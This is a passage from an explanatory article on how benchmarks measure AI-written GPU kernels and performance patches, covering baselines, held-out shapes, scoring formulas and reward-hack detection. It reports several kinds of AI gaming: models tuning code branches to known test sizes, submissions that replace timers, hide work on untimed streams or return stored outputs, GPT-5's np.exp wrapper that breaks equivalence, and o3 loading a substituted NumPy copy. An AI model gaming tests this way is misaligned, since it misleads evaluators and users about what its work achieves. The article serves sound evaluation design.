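Some kernels in the largest group don't check the configuration explicitly. For a cryptographic multiplication, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a small table for each thread. The compiler copies this routine into the kernel three times in the tested mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. Fifteen copies need more registers than the chip has, so the speedup fell from 2.10× in the tested mode to 0.34× in the held-out mode. The model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out mode.

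Averaging can also favor one size. In another attempt at the magnet simulation, Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.96× the old code's speed at both larger tested sizes. The harness still kept it because the geometric mean over the three sizes was 1.13×, which implies a speedup of about 1.6× at the smallest. At the held-out size the kernel ran at 0.94×. The harness's per-size timings already showed that a user with large grids would have been better off with the old code.

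Gallego describes the pattern as gaming that needs no attacker, since nobody asked the models to exploit the test. GPT-5.5 openly explained one branch with "since the benchmark sizes are already known", and Opus 4.7 described another as a fast path for the benchmark case. The task texts required kernels to read their parameters at runtime and work for any parameter values. Most of the kernels complied literally, by reading the parameter and then branching on its value. The sampling kernel violated the requirement because it doesn't work at 24 dimensions.

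### Choosing the hidden test

Gallego recommends measuring both speed and correctness on the held-out configuration. Eight of the nine kernels with neglected code gave correct answers there but ran slower than the starting kernel, so a correctness check alone would have passed them.

The hidden test size should also be hard to guess. The sizes 1536 and 192 exposed GPT-5.5's branches only because they aren't powers of two. If the hidden size is 512, a model can write a branch for it along with those for 256 and 1024, and the test then measures how well the model predicts test sizes.

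Three of the task texts mistakenly included the held-out configuration, and four wins that count as transfers came from kernels with a branch written for it. Gallego reran these three tasks with and without the disclosure. On one of them, GPT-5.5's kernel reached 2.31× on the held-out configuration with the disclosure and 0.68× without it. But the overall number of passes hardly changed, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without, because most kernels were fast on the held-out configurations anyway.

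Searching the source for branches on sizes is an easy first check, but it would miss the kernel that ran out of registers, and it would also flag good code. On one hashing task, for example, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of the three widths listed in the task text, tuned all three equally, and still gained 1.06× on the held-out width.

Gallego also concludes that wording in the task doesn't help, which goes beyond the evidence. The prompt didn't forbid favoring the tested configurations, so the study can't show that models would have ignored such an instruction.

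### Wrong kernels that pass at one size

A fixed shape can hide errors as well as slow code. Martínez and Sorensen checked this on the current form of KernelBench's softmax problem. Each row now has 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs are still far below the tolerance, averaging 0.0000025, one-fortieth of the new tolerance of 0.0001. The test accepted a kernel that skips half the outputs, one that stores every value one position too far to the right, and one whose threads don't wait for each other's results. On a smaller matrix, the first two had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the tolerance.

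*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberate mistakes of the kind language models make. According to the paper, all nine faulty kernels pass a check at one fixed shape. A test with varied sizes and stricter tolerances caught all nine and accepted all 15 correct kernels.

One of the faulty kernels gives wrong answers only at some row sizes. It computes softmax on rows padded to the next power of two and fills the extra positions with 0 instead of minus infinity. For the row (0, 0, 0), each output should be 1/3, but the kernel pads the row to four entries, counts the extra one in the total, and returns 1/4. A row of 256 needs no padding, so the answer is right. The kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes and failed six of ten at sizes chosen to need padding. Adding more regular sizes to the test would therefore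 not have exposed the error.

Most of Sarkar's other mistakes affect nearly every size, and some are large enough that KernelBench would catch them. One kernel leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles its output. For an input of 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, which KernelBench would reject even at its original tolerance of 0.01. The softmax kernel is therefore better evidence against testing only fixed shapes than the count of nine out of nine. Sarkar wrote the mistakes, so the count also doesn't show how often models make them.

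Results for model-written kernels are mixed. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports that kernels from six models were correct at an average of 45% of shapes for attention and 22% for the hardest operation, while kernels for the nine easiest operations passed at every shape. Such an average can combine models whose kernels fail at every shape with models whose kernels fail only at some sizes. Of the 32 failures Xing and colleagues found, 30 were code that didn't compile. The numerical errors among the other two came mainly from wrong padding at large input sizes.

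### Taking shapes from real use

Evaluators can record the input sizes that occur in real use instead of guessing which ones matter. Xing and colleagues ran several language models on real user prompts in SGLang, a program for serving such models to users, and recorded the kernel calls. They built FlashInfer-Bench from these recordings. Its later version has 79 kernel tasks and 2,474 workloads, or sets of inputs.

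Each task text states which dimensions are constant and which vary. In a matrix multiplication from a language model, for example, the size of the weight matrix is constant, while the number of input rows depends on how many requests arrive together. A kernel may hard-code the constant dimensions but has to handle different values of the others.

For each call, a function called `apply()` looks up the shapes and runs the fastest kernel that passed validation on a matching workload, or the original code if no kernel qualifies. The lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds per call and added less than 0.8% to the time of a complete request.

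Specialization produced real gains on RMSNorm, a normalization step, where the AI-written kernels had a median speedup of 1.7× over FlashInfer, an expert-written library. Xing and colleagues attribute the speedup to faster memory access and unrolled loops, which FlashInfer's more general code doesn't fully exploit for small dimensions. On several harder operations, including some forms of attention, even the best AI-written kernels ran at about half FlashInfer's speed or less.

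The deployment test itself didn't show a gain. The researchers replaced one normalization kernel in SGLang and timed requests in batches of 64:

| Kernel in use | Kernel time | Request time |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

The paper describes Gemini's kernel as faster than FlashInfer's, but in the paper's own figures Gemini's was slower at every batch size. The test shows that `apply()` works and that a slow kernel delays the whole system.

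*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to any PyTorch model. The system runs the model on example inputs and records each operation's shapes, number of calls and share of the running time. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes kernels for the recorded cases. The finished package uses a new kernel only if the call matches a recorded case and the kernel was correct and faster on that case. Otherwise it uses PyTorch's eager mode.

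After 50 rounds of optimization, 14 of 33 operations in four models were faster than eager mode. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the new softmax ran 2.83 times as fast but had taken only 5.9% of the recorded time. Linear layers took 90.1%, and their new kernel ran at 0.246×. With the fallback, the package keeps the new softmax and PyTorch's linear layers, and the recorded time falls to

0.059 ÷ 2.83 + 0.941 = 0.96

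of the original, a speedup of 1.04×. Without the fallback, the slow linear layers would have made the same operations take about 3.7 times as long.

Brodsky and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the guard, a kernel could be wrong for some inputs because validation covers only the recorded examples. A guard that compares shapes catches an array of a new size, but not unusual values in an array of the usual size.

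*RealisticTritonBench* tests kernels inside the complete framework. Its 31 tasks come from merged changes to PyTorch and two programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM. After a kernel passes its unit tests, the harness runs a whole model with it and checks the model's accuracy and response time. On average, the five kernel-writing models passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks, but passed the whole-model checks as well on only 19%. Those checks required response times within about 2% of the expert's version, so the gap can include kernels that were correct but too slow.

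Some of these failures have causes other than narrow code. One kernel added its partial sums in a different order on each run, and the tiny differences built up over many layers until the model solved fewer math problems. Testing inside the framework still makes it pointless to specialize a kernel for a single shape, because the framework calls the kernel with whatever shapes the requests produce.

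### When narrow code is sound

Whether narrow code pays off depends on how much of the work has the tuned shapes. Let s be the share of the old running time spent on those shapes, a the speedup there and b the speedup on everything else. Then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (s ÷ a + (1 − s) ÷ b)

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform ran at 2.95× on the tuned sizes (a) and 0.23× on the held-out one (b). If the held-out result is typical of other sizes, the transform saves time overall only when the tuned sizes make up more than about 84% of the old running time. In another of Gallego's cases, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for multiplying two tables and neglected the general code for three or more. That kernel ran at 8.14× on the tested configurations and 0.90× on the held-out one, so it saves time overall once the tuned case makes up more than about 11% of the old running time. Both kernels count as failures to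 transfer, but many users would want the second.

If the fallback is the original code, b is 1 apart from the guard's small overhead, and any use of the tuned shapes brings a gain. The kernel still wouldn't transfer by Gallego's definition, because a 1.0× speedup is below the 1.05× threshold. That classification is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the model found a generally better method, but it matters much less to an engineer who knows which sizes the program will receive.

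A speedup at fixed shapes is sound if the code will run at shapes like those in the test and either rejects other inputs or handles them correctly. KernelBench is meant to encourage specialized kernels, so a model that hard-codes the size 4096 is doing the task as intended. It should still add a shape check, because someone may later copy the kernel into another program.

The assumption about size can also be part of the program itself. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels for all 100 Level 1 problems in Kuiper, a language that requires a machine-checked proof of correctness. Kuiper's types include the matrix dimensions, so the compiler would reject the opening example unless its author restricted it to sizes that fill whole blocks.

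In a deployed language model, the width of the layers stays fixed until someone replaces the model, while the batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of requests. A kernel can therefore safely assume a width of 4096 but shouldn't assume a batch of 64. If the owner later switches to a model with a width of 5120, the guard that checks the width fails and the original code runs, which is slower but still gives the right answers.

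## Speedups over a weak baseline

A kernel can be correct at every size and precision and still owe most of its speedup to slow code on the other side of the ratio. CUDA-L1, the model that wrote the diagonal and all-zero programs, is a good test case because Li, Sun and colleagues timed its programs against four baselines on an A100:

| Baseline | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Programs faster than the baseline |
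|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 3.12× | 1.42× | 226 of 250 (90%) |
| torch.compile, default settings | 2.77× | 1.72× | 203 of 250 (81%) |
| torch.compile, reduced-overhead mode | 2.88× | 1.67× | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| CUDA Graphs | 2.81× | 1.20× | 147 of 229 (64%) |

The last column counts only speedups above 1.01×, to exclude timing noise. Every row covers the same programs, but more than a third of them no longer count as faster when the reference code runs in a CUDA Graph. The mean barely changes because a few very large speedups dominate it regardless of the baseline. On an H100, the median speedup falls from 1.32× over eager mode to 1.04× over CUDA Graphs, and only 119 of 222 programs are faster than the CUDA Graphs baseline.

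The CUDA Graphs baseline also has weaknesses. KernelBench doesn't supply one, so the researchers had Claude 4 rewrite each reference, with up to ten attempts to get the outputs right. They don't describe any check that the rewritten code was fast. The totals are below 250 because some references could not be converted.

### Why torch.compile can be the easier target

Like DeepSeek R1's Level 1 kernels, CUDA-L1's programs do better against torch.compile than against eager mode, with medians of 1.72× and 1.42×. The medians for each level show where the reversal comes from:

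| Level | Over eager mode | Over torch.compile | Over CUDA Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single operations) | 1.28× | 1.99× | 1.38× |
| 2 (short sequences) | 1.39× | 1.55× | 1.08× |
| 3 (complete networks) | 1.94× | 1.68× | 1.08× |

On a single operation, torch.compile has little to fuse, so the overhead of compiled code can outweigh its gains. Suppose an operation takes 0.020 milliseconds in eager mode and 0.030 when compiled, and a new kernel takes 0.015. The kernel's speedup is 1.33× over eager mode and 2× over torch.compile. If the inputs were a thousand times larger, the operation would take about 20 milliseconds with either baseline, and the extra 0.010 milliseconds would be negligible. On complete networks, the compiler has much more to fuse, so it is the harder baseline to beat.

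CUDA Graphs also look slightly weaker than eager mode on Level 1, although the two medians cover different sets of problems. This is probably because a recorded graph reads its input from a fixed place in memory, so the program has to copy each new input there first. For one light operation, that copy can take as long as the operation itself.

Liu and colleagues describe torch.compile as the stricter test, and most models' scores fell when they switched to it, but whether it is stricter depends on the problems. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that torch.compile cut the time of an embedding lookup, which fetches rows from a large table, from 0.182 milliseconds in eager mode to 0.044. A new kernel that took 0.091 milliseconds would be twice as fast as eager mode but less than half as fast as the compiled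 version.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore divide the fastest available baseline time by the kernel's time, choosing among eager mode, torch.compile and an earlier set of torch.compile timings from the same hardware. This rule is sensible because a user can make the same choice. GPT-5.6 achieved verified speedups under this rule on 22 of 56 single-operation problems, with a median of 1.235× among those 22. Three other apparent speedups disappeared when the researchers timed the kernels again.

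### An LSTM in a CUDA Graph

One of CUDA-L1's Level 3 programs gets nearly all of its speedup from a single PyTorch feature. The task is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its state forward. It has six layers of 256 units and processes ten 512-step sequences together. A typical layer needs about 10 million operations per step, which an A100 could do in about half a microsecond. Launching a kernel usually takes several microseconds, so the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for the CPU.

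The model kept PyTorch's own LSTM and recorded its kernel launches in a CUDA Graph. In simplified form, with `run_lstm` standing for the PyTorch layers, the program does this:

```
# first call: record the launches
with torch.cuda.graph(self.graph):
    self.static_output.copy_(run_lstm(self.static_input))

# later calls with the same input shape: replay them
self.static_input.copy_(x)
self.graph.replay()
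return self.static_output.clone()
```

Li, Sun and colleagues timed the program with and without each of its three techniques:

| Techniques in use | Speedup |
|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs, contiguous memory and reused arrays | 3.42× |
| CUDA Graphs and contiguous memory | 2.96× |
| CUDA Graphs and reused arrays | 2.84× |
| CUDA Graphs alone | 2.77× |
| Any combination without CUDA Graphs | 1.00× |

An engineer should accept this program. Someone who runs this LSTM in eager mode would get the full 3.42× speedup, and the program has a shape guard with a fallback. It also returns a copy of its output, which avoids the stored-array bug in the 121× all-zero program.

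But an evaluator who wants to know how well the model writes kernels should put the reference in a CUDA Graph as well. The evaluator can estimate the result from the ablation. If the graph alone makes the reference 2.77× faster, the model's remaining advantage is 3.42 ÷ 2.77, or 1.23×.

Readers cannot reproduce the 3.42× speedup from the listings in Li, Sun and colleagues' blog post. The reference listing returns the LSTM's final hidden state, while the optimized one returns the last linear layer's output, which has a different shape. The post may simply pair the wrong listings, but a harness would reject this pair.

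### The complaint about CUDA-L1

An outside tester raised the same objection on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Li, Sun and colleagues. The tester reported that CUDA-L1's programs used CUDA Graphs and special PyTorch settings while the baseline used neither, and argued that a fair test would give them to both or neither. The tester said these features could usually explain speedups of up to about 3×, and also found timing errors and programs that only called PyTorch functions. After correcting the measurements and removing the framework features from five randomly chosen problems, the tester found speedups below 1.5× on all five.

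Five problems are a small sample, and the tester posted no detailed measurements. The result is also less damaging than it sounds, because the paper's median speedup over eager mode is only 1.42×. But the argument about equal treatment doesn't depend on the sample, and the LSTM ablation supports it.

A single baseline setting can turn a speedup into a slowdown. In *KernelBench-Verified*, allowing the baseline to use TF32 cuts GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 from 1.67× to 0.88×. With the problems in BF16, where PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63×. So a model can still write useful kernels that beat a properly configured eager baseline, mostly by fusing operations.

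The CUDA-L1 team replied that it had added comparisons with torch.compile and CUDA Graphs, corrected the timing, and released the CUDA Graph versions of the references. These changes answer much of the complaint, and the added baselines let readers see that the median speedup falls to 1.20×. The reply didn't address the special PyTorch settings. Li, Sun and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and its abstract still leads with 3.12× over the default baseline before giving the speedups over the other baselines.

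An earlier abstract claimed an average speedup of 17.7×. The drop to 3.12× seems to be due mainly to timing rather than baselines. In the team's first implementation, 82 of the 250 programs did work on parallel streams that the timer didn't measure, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×.

### When a naive baseline is the right one

Many people do run plain PyTorch, and for them the speedup over it is what matters. METR made this case in February 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. Its agent ran eight attempts at a time, starting each new one from an earlier result chosen according to its speed. Most models got 300 attempts per problem and could write PyTorch, Triton or CUDA. With o3-mini, the agent averaged a 1.81× speedup over plain PyTorch, and taking the best result from any model on each problem raised the average to 2.01×. The best results from the original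 KernelBench runs, which gave models little or no such support, averaged only 1.05×.

METR's estimate that this optimization paid for itself after 27 hours on an H100 can be unpacked with a short calculation. A speedup of s saves this share of the running time:

share saved = 1 − 1 ÷ s

A 1.81× speedup saves 45% of the running time, so 27 hours of the old code would take about 15 hours. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the 12 hours saved are worth $30, which is consistent with METR's statement that it spent up to $35 per agent on a problem. Human engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so they pay off only on much larger workloads. METR thought the agents could be useful for projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing.

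The estimate depends on the code the user already has. Suppose a user already runs torch.compile, and the new kernel is only 1.2 times as fast. It saves 17% of the time, so saving the same 12 hours takes about 72 hours of use. If the kernel is slower than the user's current code, it never saves those 12 hours.

For this reason METR called KernelBench more representative of small research groups than of large-scale applications. It estimated that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years optimizing the code that runs each model architecture. METR's agents could not even adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints, but that result is now out of date. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, won a contest for kernels on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with code written entirely by agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The concern about easy starting points remains. In July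 2026, METR (2026) still considered it plausible that agents could solve many textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimized algorithms.

The measurements by Agarwal and colleagues show how little room large language models leave. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the running time went to kernels such as cuBLAS multiplications and FlashAttention, which the researchers class as already optimal. Only 8.9% went to operations that AI-written kernels might improve. Even if a new kernel sped up all of those operations by the median of 1.235×, the total saving would be

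0.089 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.235) = 0.017, or 1.7%

Since GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on only 22 of 56 problems, 0.7% is a better estimate than the paper's 1.32%, which matches its better results on recommender systems. In a recommender system, 58% of the time went to operations that could be improved, and the projected saving was 8.6%. A speedup over PyTorch is therefore more informative about recommender systems than about the first kind of workload.

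*KernelBench-Verified* keeps an eager baseline for three other reasons. torch.compile fails on some models, such as those whose control flow depends on the data. The standard KernelBench protocol uses eager mode, and the study aimed to correct that protocol, not replace it. Beating plain PyTorch is also a separate question from beating a compiler. These are good reasons to report the eager result. The study adds that an eager baseline favors the models being evaluated on Levels 2 and 3, but this isn't always true, since CUDA-L1's median speedup on Level 2 is higher over torch.compile than over eager mode.

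### Correct kernels that are slower than the library

A kernel may pass every correctness check and still be too slow to be worth using. In *Correct but Slow*, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied 22 kernels written in Triton and TileLang, two languages for GPU code, on two types of GPU. One TileLang kernel for LayerNorm, which rescales each row of numbers using the row's mean and variance, passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch.

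The slow normalization kernels mostly had mistakes that a programmer could fix, such as adding up a row one number at a time. Adding 4,096 numbers that way takes 4,095 sequential additions. If many threads add pairs of numbers at the same time, then pairs of those sums, and so on, they finish in 12 rounds. Convolutions and large matrix multiplications, however, stayed slower than the library even after optimization because of limits in how the languages generate and tune code.

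Such kernels make misleading baselines. If a task's author supplied the slow LayerNorm as the starting code, a model could achieve a speedup of more than 300× by calling PyTorch's standard function. The user of that code would benefit, but the speedup would be that large only because the author chose a poor baseline.

Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang propose two lightweight checks. One compares the kernel's speed with the library's, and the other measures how much of the hardware's capacity the kernel uses. Together they caught every slow kernel in the study. The checks complement each other because a kernel can match a poor library routine, or use little of the hardware's capacity on an operation where nobody has done better.

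Slow but correct kernels are also common in AI-written code. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems for writing Triton kernels on 176 tasks. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than PyTorch's eager mode, and the median speedup was 1.0008×. Over three rounds of repair, one system raised its rate of correct answers from 18% to 31%, but its average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44× because the newly repaired kernels were slower than those that had worked from the start. One kernel that became correct in the last round ran at 0.076×, about 13 times slower than PyTorch.

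### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench is designed to make slow reference code harmless. Lin and colleagues had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, including language, image, audio and video models. After sampling and review they released 235 problems for the B200, a Blackwell GPU:

| Category | Problems | Content |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 94 | Single operations from real models |
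| L2 | 82 | Larger blocks of several operations |
| Quant | 33 | Operations on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers |
| FlashInfer-Bench | 26 | Operations used when serving language models |

Forty-six of the problems cover the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. Most problems have 16 workloads with different input sizes.

The scoring baseline is separate from the readable PyTorch reference. To produce it, several AI agents optimize the reference independently. The next round of agents can build on all the valid solutions, and the fastest solution at the end becomes the baseline.

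A table in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows what can happen without this separation. Its kernels are between about 400 and 2,000 times as fast as a PyTorch reference. On a workload with a batch size of 8, the kernel takes 1.6 times as long as on another with a batch size of 1, while the reference takes 7 times as long. The speedup therefore rises from 416× to 1,803×. The reference probably handles the items in a batch one after another.

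The scoring formula applied earlier to the diagonal rewrite can also be written as

S = 1 ÷ (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) ÷ (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the scoring baseline's and T_SOL the speed-of-light bound. An incorrect kernel scores 0. Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds, the scoring baseline takes 100 and a slow reference takes 1,000. A kernel that takes 100 is 10 times as fast as the reference, but it scores

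S = 1 ÷ (1 + (100 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50)) = 0.5

The last column below gives the scores if the slow reference also served as the baseline:

| Kernel time (µs) | Speedup over the reference | Score with T_b = 100 | Score with T_b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 5× | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10× | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 16.7× | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 20× | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the slow baseline, a kernel that takes twice the minimum time already scores 0.95, so the score needs a strong baseline as well as the hardware bound.

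In the benchmark's first results, the agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732. Lin and colleagues calculated this with the PyTorch reference as T_b, so the median solution closed about 63% of the gap between the reference and the bound. When these solutions become the scoring baselines, they will score 0.5 by definition. At the median they ran 2.0 to 3.4 times as fast as the references, depending on the category, so anyone who matched them could have advertised a speedup of that size over the references.

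Across all the workloads, speedup over the reference had almost no correlation with distance from the hardware limit (r = 0.10, with both on logarithmic scales). Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference takes 1,000 microseconds, the kernel takes 100 and the bound is 5. The kernel has a 10× speedup but takes 20 times the minimum. If the figures are instead 120, 100 and 90, the speedup is only 1.2×, but the kernel takes about 1.1 times the minimum. On any one workload, though, speedup and S always rank kernels in the same order, because both depend only on the kernel's time. The choice of metric matters when results are averaged over many problems or compared between them.

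Lin and colleagues also report that S correlates almost perfectly (r = 0.98) with the share of the gap a solution closes. This correlation is weak support for the score because it follows from the formulas. If the reference is the baseline and f is the share of the gap closed, S equals 1 ÷ (2 − f).

Of the 589 submissions (14.5%) flagged for reward hacking, 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on streams the timer didn't record, and 67 returned stored outputs. Most of the rest lowered the precision. Such exploits are especially harmful when agents also produce the baselines, because a faked time used as T_b would make every legitimate kernel look slow. A person therefore reviews each solution before it can become a baseline.

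The design has drawbacks. NVIDIA keeps the scoring baselines secret for now, so outsiders can't check whether they are strong, and it may replace them later, which would change the score of an unchanged kernel. The harness also forbids submissions from using CUDA streams, while some baselines rely on torch.compile, which may use them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a submission may therefore be unable to fully match its baseline. They expect little effect on large language-model kernels, which seldom benefit from multiple streams. Such a mismatch would reverse the one CUDA-L1's critic complained of, in which the candidate had the extra features.

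### Stating a speedup

An honest claim includes the baseline and its settings, such as the number format, whether TF32 is on, and which mode of torch.compile or CUDA Graphs it uses. "Faster than PyTorch" could refer to any row of CUDA-L1's table. For the LSTM, a complete claim would be that the program ran 3.42 times as fast as eager mode on an A100 and about 1.23 times as fast as the same LSTM in a CUDA Graph.

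The claim also needs software versions, because a new release can change the baseline by changing the compiler, the vendor libraries or the default precision. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, report using PyTorch 2.5.0 with CUDA 12.4 on an NVIDIA L40S. Naming the GPU matters just as much. Wang and colleagues timed the same correct kernels on six GPUs, measuring PyTorch again on each, and found that 18% were slower than PyTorch on an A100 and 76% were slower on an L20.

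An average speedup depends on how it counts kernels that are slower than the baseline. In *CuTeGen* (2026), kernels from an earlier system, CudaForge, average 0.89× the speed of PyTorch, but keeping PyTorch wherever it was faster raises the average to 1.45×. The same rule raises the average for CuTeGen's own kernels from 1.71× to 2.16×. The higher averages are right for a user who tests each kernel and installs only the faster ones, but they overstate the speed of the kernels themselves.

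An evaluator measuring how well a model writes kernels should allow the same framework features in the baseline and in the model's code. If the goal is to measure what a particular user would gain, the baseline should be the code that user runs today, even if it is plain PyTorch, and the evaluator should report that baseline with the speedup.

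## Patches to real codebases and the judges that classify them

An evaluator can avoid a weak baseline by comparing the model with an expert who has already optimized the same code. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 102 tasks from ten software projects, including 36 from NumPy, the main Python library for arrays of numbers, and 34 from pandas, which handles tables of data. Each task comes from a change in the project's history in which a developer made something much faster. The AI agent gets the code from before that change and a script that uses the slow operation, and writes a patch, or set of edits.

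A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert cut a run from 10 seconds to 2, the agent's version can take at most 2 ÷ 0.95, or 2.1 seconds. When a task has several tests, the harness combines the speedups with the harmonic mean:

combined speedup = n ÷ (1 ÷ s₁ + 1 ÷ s₂ + … + 1 ÷ sₙ)

A patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower has a geometric mean speedup of 10× but a harmonic mean of 0.2×. Scoring by the harmonic mean therefore makes it hard to succeed with a shortcut that speeds up one test and slows the others.

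According to the prompt, the changed code must also be functionally equivalent to the original, and the agent shouldn't overoptimize for the inputs in the script.

### A table of every possible answer

In one task, the expert had sped up NumPy's exponential function, `np.exp`, for half-precision (FP16) numbers. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, present GPT-5's patch for this task as a reward hack. In simplified form, it adds this code to the file that runs when a user imports NumPy:

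```
original_exp = core.umath.exp
table = None

def exp(x, out=None, where=True, dtype=None, **other):
    global table
    plain_call = not other and out is None and where is True
    if plain_call and dtype in (None, np.float16):
        a = np.asarray(x)
        if a.dtype == np.float16:
            if table is None:
                patterns = np.arange(65536, dtype=np.uint16)
                inputs = patterns.view(np.float16).astype(np.float32)
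                table = original_exp(inputs).astype(np.float16)
            return table[a.view(np.uint16)]
    return original_exp(x, out=out, where=where, dtype=dtype, **other)

np.exp = exp    # replaces the public function
```

An FP16 number has 16 bits, so there are only 65,536 possible inputs. The patch computes the exponential of each one and stores the answers in a table. At 2 bytes per answer, the table takes up 128 KiB. To find an answer, the program reads the input's 16 bits as a whole number and uses it as a position in the table. For example, the bits of the number 1 read as 15,360, and the table holds 2.71875 at that position, the closest FP16 number to *e*.

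The table can be exact, meaning that every entry is the FP16 number closest to the true answer. GPT-5's code calculates the entries in 32 bits, which leaves 13 spare significant bits before the final rounding. A developer could check all 65,536 entries in a moment. Lookups are fast because the table fits in the cache of a modern server processor. A table for 32-bit numbers would be impractical because it would need 2³² entries of 4 bytes each, or 16 GiB.

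### What is wrong with the patch

The printed code doesn't support the possible objection that the patch does its setup work outside the timed run. Importing NumPy only installs the wrapper, and the first call with FP16 numbers builds the table. In the sample test that Shetty and colleagues print, the harness prepares the data before it starts timing a single run. In a test like that, GPT-5's measured time would include building the table unless the preparation had already called the function on FP16 numbers.

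The setup can still slow down some users' programs. Suppose the original function takes 10 nanoseconds per number and a lookup takes 2. Building the table then takes about 0.66 milliseconds, and the patch saves time only after a program has processed about 82,000 numbers. A short script that needs ten exponentials would run much slower than before.

Shetty and Jain object that GPT-5's patch speeds up only the exact case that some tests use. But the patch's table covers every FP16 value and arrays of any size, so GPT-5 didn't memorize the test inputs. The expert's patch was also for FP16.

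The stronger objection is to the last line, which replaces `np.exp` with an ordinary Python function. The original is what NumPy calls a universal function, an object with extra methods that also works with other libraries' data types. Several uses of it change under the printed code:

| Use with FP16 numbers | Original NumPy | GPT-5's patch |
|---|---|---|
| `np.exp(x)` on a plain array | Correct | Correct, and faster for enough numbers |
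| `np.exp(x, out=y)`, which writes into an existing array | Correct | Correct, at the old speed |
| `np.exp(column)` on a pandas column | A column with its row labels | A plain array without the labels |
| `np.exp.at(x, [0, 2])`, which changes only the chosen entries | Works | Stops with an error |
| `np.exp(x)` with x = 20, which is too large for FP16 | Infinity, with a warning | Infinity, usually without a warning |

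Building the table also causes an overflow, because the table includes the exponential of 65,504. If a program has set NumPy to treat overflows as errors, its first FP16 call will fail even when the input is 1.

The patch therefore breaks the functional equivalence rule, although the plain `np.exp(x)` call really is faster. A NumPy maintainer would reject it because it loses features. The table would have been a reasonable proposal if GPT-5 had put it inside the compiled FP16 code, because `np.exp` would have remained a universal function and all the uses above would still have worked.

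The expert added FP16 routines to the built-in operation and CPU dispatch, which picks the version that suits the user's processor. This also speeds up code that reaches the operation without going through the public name `np.exp`. GPT-5's patch leaves such code at its old speed because it doesn't change the built-in operation.

Experts also write code that helps only some users. NumPy's *Intel's Short Vector Math Library has been merged as a git submodule* describes faster versions of `exp` and 21 other functions, but only for processors with AVX-512, instructions that handle 512 bits at a time. A lookup table would work on any processor. The expert's specialization is acceptable because users of other processors lose nothing.

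An evaluator learns little from GPT-5's wrapper about whether the model can improve compiled code. Earlier models used wrappers too. Shetty and colleagues describe one that o4-mini wrote to replace a NumPy function for substituting text. It joined all the strings in an array, made the substitution once and split the result. It also cut the results to the array's original string length, so replacing "cat" with "tiger" in an array of three-letter strings would give "tig". The tests caught this error. Given ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks whose expert patches were pure Python and 4.0% of the others, so avoiding compiled code was a reasonable strategy.

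o3's patch for another NumPy task is a clear case of cheating, because it made Python load a separately installed copy of NumPy, with o3's own function inserted, in place of the code it was supposed to improve.

### How HackDetector decides

In their original paper, Shetty and colleagues wrote that the task specifications and tests were catching such problems. About five months later, Shetty and Jain reported that many hacks passed the tests, and they introduced HackDetector to find them. For each patch, the system collects the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric for telling improvement from gaming. It then asks GPT-5 several times whether the patch is a reward hack and why. The system records the majority verdict and uses the share of answers that agree with it as the confidence. If GPT-5 calls the patch a hack four times out of five, the system records a hack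 with 80% confidence.

Voting reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose GPT-5 is wrong 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if it always misreads the same 20% of patches, the majority is wrong on all of them, and the reported confidence is 100%. So the confidence measures how consistent GPT-5 is, not how often it is right.

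HackDetector classified about 30% of the models' attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, reaching 30% for o3. Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup removed most of these, leaving 1% to 5%, or one to five of the 102 tasks. Scores were low enough that even these few hacks changed the rankings. When Shetty and Jain stopped counting hacks as successes, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

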